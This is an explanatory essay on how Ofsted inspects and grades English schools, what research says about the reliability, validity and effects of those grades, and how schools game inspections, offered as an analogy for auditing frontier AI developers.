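# Ofsted-style inspection and published grades as a model for auditing frontier AI developers

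## How does Ofsted inspect a school, and why compare that with auditing an AI developer?

The Office for Standards in Education, Children's Services and Skills (Ofsted) is the public body that inspects schools in England. Its inspectors visit every state-funded school about once every four years, judge it against a published standard, and publish grades that any parent can read. Poor grades bring further visits and can lead the government to change who runs the school.

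Some campaigners and policy researchers want the state to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. One tool for this is the audit, in which an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. School inspection has a longer history than AI auditing, and researchers have studied both whether the grades are right and what schools do to influence them. The comparison is an analogy, so applying any finding about schools to AI developers takes a separate argument.

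### How a school comes up for inspection

The law requires Ofsted to inspect a school within five school years of the end of the school year in which it last did so. In practice the gap is about four years, according to Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2026), which sets out the rules in force since September 2026. If the last visit under the older rules left inspectors with doubts, the next full inspection follows after about two and a half years. Ofsted usually first inspects a new school in its third year. It can also visit any school at any time if it has concerns.

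A headteacher knows roughly which year the inspectors will come, but not which week. The lead inspector normally phones between 9.30 and 10am on a Monday, and the two-day inspection can start the next day. After a holiday, the call may come on a Tuesday instead. A school that has heard nothing by mid-morning on Monday can usually assume it has another week. Ofsted can also inspect without notice, in which case the lead inspector phones about 15 minutes before arriving.

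Inspection timing is about to become more predictable. On 8 December 2026 the education secretary, Lucy Powell, announced that schools will get date windows for their inspections, though inspectors may visit earlier if serious concerns arise. There will also be no routine inspections just before Christmas, just before the summer holidays or in the week of national primary-school tests (National Governance Association, *Ofsted announces further reforms to ease pressures on schools*, 2026). The chief inspector, Martyn Oliver, had told schools in November to expect some reforms "really quickly" and others probably the following September (Chantler-Hicks, *Some Ofsted reforms could happen 'really quickly', says Oliver*, 2026).

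Ofsted uses two kinds of inspector. His Majesty's Inspectors are Ofsted employees, while Ofsted Inspectors work part-time on contract. Many of the contractors also work in schools, so a team may include people who will themselves face inspection. Since November 2025, a full-time His Majesty's Inspector has had to lead every school inspection, a change Ofsted announced that September. Ofsted picks the team and pays both kinds of inspector. The school pays nothing for a routine inspection, but Ofsted may charge for one the governors request. The lead inspector asks about conflicts of interest during the first phone call.

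### Two days in a school

Ofsted's *School inspection operating guide for inspectors* (2026) describes the visit almost hour by hour. Because it is a set of instructions, it does not show how closely each team follows them.

The lead inspector starts on the Monday by reading the previous report, Ofsted's summary of the school's data, parents' survey responses, recent press coverage and any complaints. A complaint may influence where inspectors look, but they are not allowed to base a grade on it. The headteacher then joins a video call of up to 90 minutes to describe the school's circumstances and priorities, and to say where the school thinks it stands on the grading scale for each area.

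By 8am on the first day, the school must hand over records that include minutes of governors' meetings, attendance and exclusion figures, a list of pupils it has removed from its roll with the reasons, and the register of background checks on staff. Ofsted does not ask for lesson plans, predicted results or internal tracking data, and it tells schools not to prepare anything specially.

Much of the evidence comes from "learning walks", in which an inspector and a school leader visit lessons together, look at pupils' work and ask pupils what they are learning. Inspectors do not grade individual lessons or teachers. In primary schools they also listen to some of the weaker readers read an unfamiliar book. Inspectors choose about six or more pupils to follow in detail, concentrating on those who are disadvantaged, have special educational needs or are known to social services. They visit these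 pupils in class, review their work and talk to the staff who know them.

Inspectors spend much of the remaining time on interviews. They meet a randomly chosen group of staff, usually see governors without the school's leaders, and question pupils about safety with no other adult present. A school that stopped inspectors from speaking to any pupils would probably fail the safeguarding judgement for that reason alone, since inspectors could not gather the evidence needed to pass the school.

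Even so, a good deal of the evidence reaches inspectors through the people whose work they are judging. Leaders accompany the learning walks and supply the list from which inspectors pick pupils to follow. They can ask inspectors to stay away from a particular teacher, such as one in a formal process over poor performance. They also join the inspectors at regular meetings to go over the emerging evidence. If reliable evidence supports a grade in some area by the end of the first day, and the leaders agree, the team may settle on a provisional view and stop gathering direct evidence there. Ofsted expects this mostly where the evidence matches the school's self-assessment. This is a sensible way to save time in a two-day visit, but it also means that a school with a plausible account of itself can attract less scrutiny. The instructions are stricter on safeguarding, where inspectors must probe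 beyond what the school presents.

### From evidence to grades

The inspection framework is the published document that says what inspectors look at and how they grade it. Most of the detail now sits in a companion text, Ofsted's *State-funded school inspection toolkit* (2026), which runs to 77 pages. Every school gets a grade in six core areas:

- inclusion, meaning how well the school identifies and supports pupils who face disadvantage or other barriers
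- curriculum and teaching
- achievement
- attendance and behaviour
- personal development and wellbeing
- leadership and governance

A school gets one further grade if it has nursery or reception classes and another if it has a sixth form. The results appear on a report card, which has no overall grade. Inspectors start in the middle of the five-point scale, asking whether the school reaches the expected standard, and work up from there.

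| Grade | When inspectors give it |
|---|---|
| Exceptional | The school reaches all the expected and strong standards, and clear evidence shows that it meets the additional ones for this grade |
| Strong standard | The school reaches all the expected and all the strong standards |
| Expected standard | The school reaches all the expected standards |
| Needs attention | The school misses at least one expected standard but shows no sign of the most serious failings |
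| Urgent improvement | At least one of the listed serious failings applies |

Ofsted calls this rule "secure fit". Standards are not averaged, so excellence on nine cannot make up for failure on a tenth. For example, Schools Week's *Ofsted: the key changes to school inspection from September 2026* reports that leaders must now show that they engage promptly with pupils and families to reduce barriers to learning, and a school whose leaders fail to do so cannot reach the expected standard for inclusion. Inspectors still have some discretion, because they must decide which inconsistencies are too minor to lower a grade. *Powell announces raft of Ofsted inspection changes* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that the December announcement included a move from "secure fit" to "secure judgment", which will soon give inspectors more freedom to use their professional judgement.

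Inspectors judge safeguarding, which covers how a school protects children from harm, as "met" or "not met" rather than grading it on the scale. To meet the standard, a school must satisfy every requirement, including an open culture in which staff act on concerns and proper checks on new employees. Inspectors give the school every chance to correct small administrative errors before they leave. For a larger problem, they can suspend the inspection for up to three months while the school fixes it, provided that every other area is at least at the expected standard and children face no significant risk.

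Most research on Ofsted dates from when it used a scale of four grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement and inadequate. Inspectors graded separate aspects of a school and also gave a single grade for "overall effectiveness", which parents and newspapers quoted. Ofsted stopped giving state schools the overall grade in September 2024, after a headteacher's death and the coroner's inquiry into it, and introduced report cards on 10 November 2025. By the end of the old system, about 90% of schools were good or outstanding, according to Ofsted's (2025) report on the consultation that led to the new one, so parents could learn rather little from the grades about how schools differed. The new scale has a shorter record, although Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?*, could already draw on more than 3,000 inspections.

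### Checking, publication and what follows

On the second afternoon the team agrees provisional grades at a meeting to which the school's leaders are invited. The school may share the result with governors and close colleagues, but not yet with parents. After internal checks, Ofsted sends the school a draft report card, usually within 18 working days of the end of the inspection. The school then has five working days to point out factual errors, and it can also challenge the grades through a formal complaint. The final version normally arrives within 30 working days of the inspection. Ofsted puts it online five working days later, and the school must make sure every parent gets a copy.

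Ofsted puts the worst outcomes through an extra check. If inspectors provisionally place a school in a "category of concern", a separate group of experienced inspectors reviews all the evidence and can confirm the decision, recommend different grades or ask for more evidence. Disagreements go to a regional director and, if necessary, a national one. All of these people work for Ofsted, so the check is internal.

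What happens next depends on how bad the grades are. Ofsted's *School monitoring operating guide for inspectors* (2026) gives the timetable:

- A school with any area at "needs attention" gets an introductory call, typically within three months of publication, and normally one return visit within two years.
- A school that "requires significant improvement" may get up to five visits in 18 months.
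- A school in "special measures" may get up to six visits in two years. Ofsted uses this category when a school fails to give pupils an acceptable education and its leaders have not shown that they can put that right.

On return visits, inspectors can raise the weak grades, though usually no higher than the expected standard. They cannot lower a grade unless they turn the visit into a full inspection.

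The government imposes the heavier consequences. When a school run by a local authority falls into a category of concern, the government must by law order it to become an academy, a state-funded school controlled by a trust. The government may move a school that is already an academy to a different trust. A local-authority school in special measures also needs the chief inspector's permission to hire newly qualified teachers.

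### What makes this a distinct model

Five features do most to define Ofsted's model, and anyone borrowing from it would have to decide which to take. The first is legal power. Inspectors have a right of entry under the Education Act 2005, and people and organisations must by law give them the information they need, so a school cannot decline an inspection or negotiate its scope.

Ofsted also inspects all state schools against one public standard, which headteachers can read before an inspection. It usually revises the standard once a year. Ofsted's *Summary of changes* (2026) includes new wording for September 2026 on challenging leaders over patterns in how they record attendance, and on responding to schools that remove pupils from the roll in the school's own interest. A public standard is fairer than a secret one, but schools can also see from it exactly what to prepare.

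Visiting experts then use their judgement to apply that standard. They consider data, but don't use a formula to turn exam results into a grade. Ofsted publishes their conclusions as grades, which are short enough for a parent to compare two schools in a minute. Schools value favourable grades enough to advertise them, and those with an old "outstanding" or "good" may keep displaying the official logo until their next full inspection.

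Finally, Ofsted's grades have consequences. The education department, rather than Ofsted, imposes the most serious ones when it decides what to do about a school's management.

### Why an AI developer invites the comparison

There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main products are very large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical values that an automated training process sets. Nobody, including the engineers who trained a model, can yet tell from those values how it will behave in every new situation, so people learn about its safety mainly by testing it.

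Outsiders can test what a company releases, but they generally cannot see the training data, the versions used only inside the company, the test results it chose not to publish, or how well it protects the model from theft. The company controls access to all of this and has commercial reasons to present it favourably. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because the harms that worry regulators most, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, would be rare and very large.

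A parent choosing a school has a milder version of the same problem. The parent can read the exam results and go to the open day, but cannot sit in on lessons for a week or check how the school handled its last report of abuse. An inspector can do both, and then reports publicly. The case for inspecting AI developers in the same way is that there, too, insiders hold the information and want a good result, while outsiders bear some of the risk.

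Few people seem to have proposed copying Ofsted outright, and no well-known plan appears to be called "Ofsted for AI". The closest proposals are for a regulator or testing body with some of Ofsted's features. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) made the most general case, that governments already monitor other sectors closely to inform policy and could do the same for AI. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* calls on the British government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

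*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and calls for enforceable national oversight on the grounds that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In a version for the United Kingdom, ControlAI proposes licences, so that only developers and operators that meet safety requirements could carry on with their work. This is stricter than school inspection in that a licence is required before the activity begins, whereas Ofsted usually first inspects a new school in its third year.

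*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a post by staff at the think tank founded by the former prime minister, describes the institute's proposal for a national laboratory called AI Sentinel. The laboratory would research and test safe AI and serve as the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. The staff expect the control of AI to remain an open research problem, so they want researchers and regulators to work unusually closely together. This points to a difficulty in copying Ofsted. Ofsted could write its toolkit from existing legal duties, professional standards and published research on schools, but an AI inspectorate would have to write much of its standard while the underlying science was still unsettled.

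## Do inspection grades measure school quality, and does inspection improve schools?

A school inspected over two days against a public standard can still get the wrong grade, and may not improve as a result of the inspection. Researchers have studied three separate questions: whether two inspectors who see the same school independently reach the same judgement (reliability), whether the grade tracks how good the school is (validity), and whether inspection changes the school (effect). An inspectorate can do well on one and badly on another. For example, two inspectors who graded schools on the state of their paintwork might agree every time but learn nothing about the teaching.

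On Ofsted's old four-point scale, "requires improvement" used to be called "satisfactory", and the bottom grade was called "unsatisfactory" and "inadequate" at different times. Researchers usually say that a school with the bottom grade has failed.

### Do two inspectors agree?

The most direct test is in Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017). Two inspectors visited each school on the same day for a "short inspection", a one-day check on a school already graded "good". Each inspector had to conclude that the school was still good, that it might now be outstanding, or that there was too little evidence that it was still good. Either of the last two conclusions would normally turn the visit into a full inspection. Both inspectors attended the opening meeting with the headteacher but were then supposed to work separately, and each had to email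 a conclusion to Ofsted's regional office before they compared notes.

The two inspectors agreed at 22 of the 24 schools, or 92%. Because some agreement would happen by chance, Ofsted also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.795, above the 0.7 that Ofsted had decided in advance would count as high.

The two disagreements had different causes. At one school, both inspectors heard the same presentation from the school's leaders, but one thought the school might be outstanding while the other was not sure it was still good. At the other school, the second inspector had no chance to tour lessons with the headteacher or meet the chair of governors, and wanted more evidence before ruling out a higher grade. Full inspections judged both schools good.

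This evidence is encouraging but thin. Ofsted wanted about 80 schools and arranged visits to 54, but some headteachers opted out and Ofsted's regional offices often had no second inspector to spare. With only 24 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 99%. All the schools were primaries with roughly 250 to 500 pupils, and all the inspectors were permanent Ofsted employees. Schools worried more about the part-time contractors, whom Ofsted had left out, according to a critique in Tes, a magazine for teachers. The inspectors also chose between three conclusions about schools that were already good, which is easier than placing an unknown school on the full scale.

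The paired inspectors also did not always work separately. At one of the four inspections that observers watched, the school had not prepared for two separate visits, so the inspectors did the same activities together and talked before deciding to move to a full inspection. Ofsted was "reasonably confident" that such lapses had little influence on the results, but it warned against applying the results to inspections in general.

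Agreement has been lower when inspectors judged a single piece of evidence. In the late 1990s, 173 pairs of inspectors watched the same lessons and agreed with a kappa of 0.53. Ofsted's trials in 2019 gave about 0.6 for lessons in schools and about 0.5 for pupils' workbooks. Agreement may be higher for whole inspections because they draw on several kinds of evidence. In the 2017 study, inspectors' views differed most in mid-morning, soon after they met the school's leaders, and converged as they saw lessons and talked to other people. If the same holds for AI developers, auditors who relied mainly on interviews with managers would reach rather inconsistent verdicts.

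Christian Bokhove, John Jerrim and Sam Sims examined whether grades depend on who leads the inspection, using more than 30,000 ordinary inspections from 2011 to 2019. *The strengths and limitations of using quantitative data to inform school inspections* (2024) reports that they found women judged primary schools slightly more harshly than men did, and that the gap between permanent inspectors and contractors was larger. Permanent inspectors gave the bottom grade to 9% of the primary schools where they led the inspection, compared with 4% for contractors.

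Part of that gap arises because Ofsted sends its permanent staff to weaker schools. But among schools with similar exam results, pupil backgrounds and previous grades, the odds of a lower grade were still about 50% higher with a permanent inspector in charge. The researchers estimated that a woman on the permanent staff, working with one colleague, would fail about 9% of primary schools, while a male contractor working alone would fail 4.5% of the same schools. Differences were smaller and less certain for secondary schools, and the inspector's experience made no clear difference. Some of the remaining gap could reflect differences between the schools, because Ofsted may have assigned inspectors for reasons the data don't record.

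A school's grade therefore depended to some extent on which inspector Ofsted sent, and the relative gap was widest for the grade with the worst consequences. The rule that a permanent inspector must lead every inspection should have removed the largest known difference, though permanent inspectors can still differ from one another. According to the same review, schools with an Ofsted inspector on their own staff tend to get better grades. These schools may know better what inspectors want to see, or Ofsted may recruit from good schools.

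Ofsted could make its inspectors agree more often by simplifying what they check, but inspections would then be a worse measure of school quality. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) gives the example of an inspection consisting of standard yes-or-no questions. Two teams would nearly always return the same result, but few people would think it a good way to judge education. AI auditing has the same trade-off. Two auditors will easily agree on whether a developer has published a safety framework (its plan for identifying and managing severe risks from its models), but they are much less likely to agree on whether the measures in it would work. Paired audits could measure that disagreement, but with so few frontier AI developers, it would take several rounds to collect even 24 pairs.

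### What can parents learn from a grade?

Validity is harder to test because there is no agreed measure of a good school. Researchers mostly compare grades with exam results, adjusted for what pupils could already do when they arrived, or with the views of pupils and parents.

In England, parents apply for a secondary school in the autumn before their child starts there at 11, and the child normally stays until the GCSE exams at 16. Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims looked up the latest grade that a parent choosing in October 2013 could have seen for each of 2,538 schools. By the time the child started, the inspections were almost three years old on average, and half of the headteachers in charge during them had left, according to *Are Ofsted inspections helpful for choosing secondary schools* (2023), FFT Education Datalab's summary of the research.

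They then followed the schools' results from 2014 to 2018. Pupils at schools with better grades got better exam results, but most of the gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for pupils' earlier attainment, their poverty and the school's admissions policy. Once they also allowed for the exam results that the parent could have looked up in 2013, they detected no difference between schools graded good, requires improvement and inadequate. Only pupils at outstanding schools still did better, by 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 54th percentiles.

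Inspectors might notice things that exam results don't measure, so the researchers also looked at other outcomes. They found small differences in absence and none in parents' satisfaction, and parents reported much the same standard of behaviour across the bottom three grades. In the published paper, *How useful are Ofsted inspection judgements for informing secondary school choice?*, Bokhove, Jerrim and Sims (2023) add that even the "outstanding" grade predicts exam results only if the inspection took place within the past five years.

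The age of the grades explains part of this, since their link with pupils' progress was stronger for inspections less than two years old. Inspectors may also have been right on the day. A failed school gets more visits and sometimes new managers. If these improve the school, as some research on failed schools suggests, its grade will be a poor forecast even if it was accurate when given. But that doesn't help parents, who need a forecast.

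*School quality ratings are weak predictors of students' achievement and well-being* (von Stumm, Smith-Woolley and colleagues, 2020) matched the grades of secondary schools to the GCSE results of 4,391 individual pupils. Grades accounted for 4.4% of the variation in results, and for less than 1% after adjusting for family background and test scores at age 11. On the scale from G to A*, pupils at outstanding schools were almost a full exam grade ahead of those at inadequate ones, but the adjusted gap was 0.4 of a grade. The adjusted gap between good and outstanding schools was about 0.1 of a grade.

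The same pupils answered questionnaires about matters such as happiness, bullying, homework and ambition. The average correlation between their answers and the school's grade was 0.03, close to zero. Most pupils know only one secondary school, though, so they may not know how theirs compares. The percentages also need some care, because results vary so much within every school that even a perfect measure of school quality would explain only a modest share of the differences between pupils. The gap in results is a more useful figure for a parent, and is small at a tenth of an exam grade.

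Other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Requires Improvement* (2019), a report by the education think tank EDSK, cites research in which Ofsted's overall judgement predicted a secondary school's future performance no better than the school's last two years of GCSE results did. FFT Education Datalab also found that inspectors did not seem to spot schools whose exam results were about to rise or fall. EDSK adds that 69% of primary schools below the government's minimum standard for results had a grade of good or outstanding. That figure is harder to interpret, because inspectors may have missed weak teaching or may have rightly given credit to schools whose pupils had started a long way behind.

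### Hussain's test of the grades

Iftikhar Hussain, an economist at the University of Sussex, reached a more favourable conclusion, which he set out for general readers in Education Next's *The School Inspector Calls* (2013). He asked whether grades contain information about a school beyond its published test results. This is a fair test because inspectors gave those results a lot of weight. When a school fell 10 percentile points in the national ranking, its chance of failing rose by about 3 percentage points. But about a quarter of schools in the bottom quarter for test scores were still rated good or outstanding.

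Hussain needed a measure of quality that inspectors had not seen, so he used a large government-supported survey in which 14-year-olds said how likely their teachers were to keep order, act when someone broke the rules, make pupils work to their full capacity, and set, check and mark homework. He combined the answers into a single score and compared the scores of schools with different grades. The comparison allowed for each school's test ranking, its share of pupils on free school meals, whether it was religious, and its local authority, as well as each pupil's own test scores and family circumstances.

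A difference of two grades, such as that between satisfactory and outstanding, was associated with a difference of 0.21 standard deviations in pupils' reports of their teachers. A difference of 50 percentile points in the test ranking was associated with only 0.15. For parents' satisfaction, the figure for two grades was 0.17 standard deviations, and the test ranking had no clear relationship with satisfaction once Hussain had allowed for the grade. These results cover schools across the whole scale, including those that passed.

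This conflicts with the later studies less than it seems to, because Hussain asked what teachers were doing, which inspectors can observe, while the other researchers mainly asked how well pupils did in exams up to several years later. An inspector may describe today's classrooms fairly well but still tell parents little about the next five years. The results on parents' satisfaction are harder to reconcile, since Bokhove and colleagues found no difference in satisfaction. Hussain's parents may have been judging their school closer to the time of the inspection. They could also read its published grade, and an "outstanding" grade may itself make parents more satisfied. Pupils' reports of whether their homework gets marked seem less likely to be influenced by the grade, so they are the stronger part of his evidence.

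Bradley and Taylor (2011), in *The effect of changes in teaching quality on test score gain*, also found a stronger link between inspectors' judgements and test scores. They combined inspection data with pupils' records from all state secondary schools in England and estimated that teaching quality had a substantial effect on test scores, especially for some groups of pupils. However, inspectors look at a school's test results before they judge it, so this link does not show that they could recognise good teaching without those results.

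It is also unclear how much a reader gains from having many grades for one school. Von Stumm and colleagues found that 26 separate judgements inspectors used to make mostly moved together. A single underlying factor accounted for 59% of the variation among them, and the old overall grade had a correlation of 0.93 with that factor. Either good schools tend to be good at everything, or inspectors formed a general impression that influenced each judgement. If the second explanation is right, grading AI developers in several areas could also produce much less separate information than the number of grades suggests.

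The school studies suggest checking two things about any AI safety rating: whether it adds anything to what an outsider could work out from public information, and how quickly it goes out of date. Many school grades were too old to be of much use, even though schools change slowly compared with AI developers, which may release several new models in a year. Passing both checks would not prove a rating accurate.

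### Do failed schools improve?

An inspection that tells parents little could still be worthwhile if it made schools better. But when test scores rise after a school fails an inspection, the rise can be regression to the mean rather than an effect of the inspection. Scores vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to teaching, such as an unusually weak class. Inspectors are more likely to fail a school after a bad year, and the next year will probably be better even if the school ignores everything they said.

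Hussain used the primary-school calendar to get around the problem. Pupils took national tests in the second week of May, and the results came out in mid-July. He compared two groups of schools that failed inspection in the same academic year. Inspectors failed the first group between September and November, which gave those schools up to eight months to improve before the tests. They failed the second group between mid-May and mid-July, after pupils had taken the tests but before anyone knew the results.

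Inspectors had the same past results for both groups. If the schools had merely been unlucky the year before, both groups should have recovered equally by May. The late group's scores therefore show what happens to similar schools without a failed inspection, and any extra gain in the early group is the effect of failing. This comparison works only if the two groups were otherwise alike. Hussain found that they had similar test scores the year before, previous inspection grades, and shares of white British pupils and pupils on free school meals.

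Scores in the schools that failed early were 0.12 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.07 to 0.09 higher in English. Hussain equates this to between a third and a half of a year's normal teaching, which is a large gain for eight months.

The finding covers only failing primary schools, and just 6% of schools failed between 2006 and 2009. It comes from comparing schools that failed early with schools that failed late, so it does not show how a failed school would have done if it had passed. It also cannot separate the effect of the grade from the effects of the measures that came with it. A school in the milder category of failure faced more inspections and the threat of a downgrade, while one in the more serious category could lose its head teacher and governors or receive extra money.

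### Were the gains real?

A school could also raise its scores by gaming, meaning any action that improves the inspection result more than it improves what inspectors are trying to measure. Failed schools had a strong motive to do this because inspectors would look at their test scores again. Hussain checked for gaming in three ways.

He first checked whether schools had kept weak pupils out of the tests. If they had, the pupils who took the tests would have been easier to teach, and the gains should have shrunk once he allowed for their earlier scores, special needs, home language, neighbourhood and other characteristics. The gains hardly changed.

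Hussain's second test was whether schools had concentrated on borderline pupils. The government's main target was the percentage of 11-year-olds who reached "Level 4", so a school could gain most by coaching children just below that line and neglecting the rest. Hussain therefore measured gains separately for pupils who had done badly, moderately or well in tests at age 7.

| Pupils' scores at age 7 | Gain in mathematics (standard deviations) | Gain in English (standard deviations) |
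|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Middle | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Top quarter | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The weakest pupils gained most and no group lost out. Hussain attributes this to their parents, who were poorer than average and had put less pressure on teachers before, leaving more slack for the inspection to remove. The table does not quite rule out coaching of children near the Level 4 line, since many of them could have been in the bottom quarter. In an earlier summary, *School inspections*, Hussain (2011) called the evidence on borderline pupils "mixed" but found no sign that other pupils had been harmed.

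For the third test he followed the pupils to secondary school. Gains from cramming for a particular exam should mostly disappear within three years, while some of the gains from better teaching should last. At age 14, pupils from the schools that had failed early were still ahead by an average of 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and English, roughly half of the original gain. This is good evidence that they had learned something. The fading of the other half is not proof of gaming, because test score gains also fade after honest teaching.

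*Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (Hussain, 2015), the full academic version, suggests that inspectors discourage gaming because they go into the classroom and see how a school gets its results. This is plausible and, if correct, would favour AI audits with access to a company's staff and records over public test scores alone. But it remains an interpretation, because every school in the study had both tests and inspections, so Hussain could not compare them with similar schools that had only tests. His three checks also cover only gaming of the pupils' tests, not attempts to impress the inspectors, which some headteachers have admitted to in surveys.

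### Schools on either side of the line

Allen and Burgess (2012), in *How should we treat under-performing schools?*, studied secondary schools using a different comparison, called regression discontinuity. They compared schools that just failed inspection with schools that just passed. These schools are almost equally weak, and chance or a slightly stricter inspector may have decided which ones failed. If the schools that failed then improve more, failing the inspection is the likely cause.

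Ofsted had no pass mark, so Allen and Burgess had to work out which schools were close to the boundary between passing and failing. Inspectors made between 19 and 65 smaller judgements about each school, depending on the year. For each year, Allen and Burgess calculated how the share of poor marks among these judgements related to overall failure, and used this to place every school on a single scale. They preferred to compare the 200 failing schools closest to passing with the 200 passing schools closest to failing. The two groups' results had followed similar trends before the inspection, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain any later difference between them.

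GCSE scores changed little in the first year after a school narrowly failed its inspection. After two years, they were about 0.10 standard deviations higher than they would otherwise have been (plausible range roughly 0.06 to 0.15), equivalent to one grade higher in one or two of a pupil's best eight subjects. The delay makes sense because GCSE courses last two years. When the researchers narrowed the comparison to 100 schools on each side of the pass/fail line, the estimates were smaller and much less certain.

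Secondary schools could game their results by moving pupils into easier subjects, but Allen and Burgess also found gains in compulsory subjects, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike Hussain, they found that pupils of middle and high ability gained about equally, while the weakest gained little. The pupils' ages or the type of exam may explain the difference, but neither study can settle this. Given these conflicting results, a failed inspection cannot be relied on to help the pupils who are furthest behind.

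These results also cover only schools that narrowly failed, and Allen and Burgess make no claim about the worst schools. Most of the schools that narrowly failed received a "notice to improve", which brought bad publicity, a return visit after six to eight months and another full inspection after about a year. The notice didn't restrict how they operated and came with little help. Heads still had good reason to act. Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj (2026) find that inspection grades substantially affect heads' salaries and how many heads leave state schools altogether.

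A public failure followed by a guaranteed return visit therefore seems to be enough to make a weak school improve, even without harsh penalties. The schools could not refuse the next inspection, and they knew that inspectors would check for improvement. A rating of an AI developer based on public information has neither feature, so it may not have the same effect. Researchers could not repeat these studies on AI developers, because such studies need hundreds of organisations, including many that fail.

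### What about everyone else?

The evidence is less favourable for schools that pass, which most do. In *The cost of regulation in education*, Rosenthal (2000) studied secondary schools inspected by Ofsted, whatever their grade, and found that inspection was associated with a small but statistically significant drop in exam results. According to Allen and Burgess, the later journal version found a fall in the year of the visit and no gain afterwards.

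A larger Newcastle University study of more than 3,000 schools found a more mixed result, according to Tes' *Ofsted 'makes results worse'*. At mixed comprehensives, the most common type of secondary school, the share of pupils with five good GCSEs was half a percentage point lower than expected in the year of an inspection, and the effect persisted. At some other types of school, including girls' comprehensives, results rose by up to two points.

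The most likely reason for a drop is that staff spend time on the inspection instead of teaching. When Rosenthal was writing, schools could get more than two months' notice, and a large team of inspectors then stayed for a week. Visits are now shorter and come with hardly any notice, so they may take less time away from teaching. An AI developer would similarly lose research time if its safety researchers had to stop work to prepare for auditors, and the loss could be serious if the safety team were small.

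No study of this kind can show what would happen without Ofsted, because Ofsted inspects every state school and there is no uninspected group to compare them with. A school may keep its standards up for years because inspectors will eventually come. That benefit could be negligible or the most valuable one inspection has, but it would not appear in a comparison of results before and after a visit.

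Some schools get poor grades repeatedly. Munoz-Chereau and colleagues (2022), as reported in the 2024 review of quantitative data in inspections, found that a poor grade can itself become an obstacle to improvement. Families with a choice go elsewhere, the school takes in more disadvantaged pupils, and more of its teachers leave. By the next inspection, the school has a harder job and fewer experienced staff.

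This need not contradict the gains that Allen and Burgess found, because a school could improve in the first few years after failing and decline later. They followed schools for no more than four years after an inspection. Pupils who chose a school after it failed would not take their GCSEs until about five years later, so any harm from a changed intake would mostly fall outside that period. The gains come from better-designed comparisons, while the decline has so far been harder to separate from the poverty and staffing problems that many of these schools already had.

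## What do schools do to look good to inspectors?

Teachers in England have described many ways of influencing an inspection, from planning unusually safe lessons to sending disruptive pupils on an outdoor trip. De Wolf and Janssens, two Dutch researchers, sorted the consequences that inspectors don't intend into three groups in 2007. Ehren, Jones and Perryman, in *Side effects of school inspection; motivations and contexts for strategic responses*, applied their scheme to 49 studies, 33 of them from England:

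- **Intended strategic behaviour:** staff deliberately try to get a better result. They may use window dressing, which means arrangements made only so that the school looks better during the visit, or misrepresentation, which means giving inspectors a false or selectively favourable account.
- **Unintended strategic behaviour:** a school moves its effort towards what inspectors check and away from what they don't, often without wanting to mislead anyone. This is narrowing.
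- **Other side effects:** these include stress, fear and extra work.

Gaming can be deliberate or not, though De Wolf and Janssens use the word only for a deliberate tactic.

### Putting on a show

The mildest tactic is to teach safer lessons. Several studies in the review describe teachers who prepared more than usual for lessons that inspectors might watch, and did more of the talking themselves to keep the class under control. Inspectors then see a more orderly and better planned lesson than usual, and pupils may find that week's lessons duller.

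Other tactics remove or falsify evidence. Belger's *Schools can't game inspections, says Ofsted* describes a message that an employee of Atam Academy in Essex apparently sent to colleagues, offering an open cupboard for any exercise books that were unmarked or contained poor work. Inspectors looking at the remaining books would have overrated the teaching and missed the pupils who most needed help. Someone leaked the message to the inspectors, and Ofsted lowered the school's grade from outstanding to requires improvement. A former head of Wapping High School in London admitted backdating a risk assessment before an inspection, which made it look as if the school had considered a danger earlier than it had.

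Schools have also changed which staff and pupils are present during an inspection. Ehren and colleagues cite a 2012 article in Tes in which teachers described schools that told weak staff to call in sick, borrowed strong teachers and artwork from other schools, and paid badly behaved pupils to stay away. In one anonymous account, a teacher who had spent one day a week for four weeks at a struggling school was asked at 8.30 one evening to take a new colleague's science classes the next morning. The school then introduced the teacher to inspectors as its acting head of science. The teacher told them the truth, and the school went into special measures. The story can't be checked, but it illustrates how a school could arrange such a deception the evening before.

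### Northgate

Jane Perryman's 2006 study of Northgate, an English secondary school, shows how these tactics combine. While Northgate was in special measures, its teachers decided that the best way out was to act as if inspectors were always there. Ofsted returned within two years after the school left special measures, under rules from 2003 that gave schools eight weeks' notice.

Managers set aside a training day for lesson plans, made everyone use the same format and put up new displays. The lead inspector had asked for the work of six pupils in each year: two strong, two average and two weak. Staff looked for weak pupils whose books "aren't too low". They also rehearsed their interviews and the morning staff briefing. When 13 inspectors squeezed into the real briefing, they heard football scores, a cricket award and news of a theatre trip, most of which staff had announced the previous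 Thursday. About 20 of the most troublesome pupils were away that week, some at an outdoor centre and others on day trips with their mentors.

The inspectors saw thorough paperwork and a united staff, but not the pupils who were hardest to teach. One manager said a year later that it was "too easy to fool Ofsted" and that she had no respect for the process. The school also stood to lose, because nobody sends help for a weakness that inspectors don't find.

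Northgate was a single school with a lot to lose, and schools no longer choose the sample of pupils or get eight weeks to prepare.

### Changing the results before inspectors see them

League tables compare schools by their exam results, and a school can manipulate its position without thinking about inspectors. But Ofsted looks at the same results, so a school that inflates them may also get a better grade. Unlike window dressing, which can end when the inspectors leave, gaming exam results may affect a pupil's qualifications for life.

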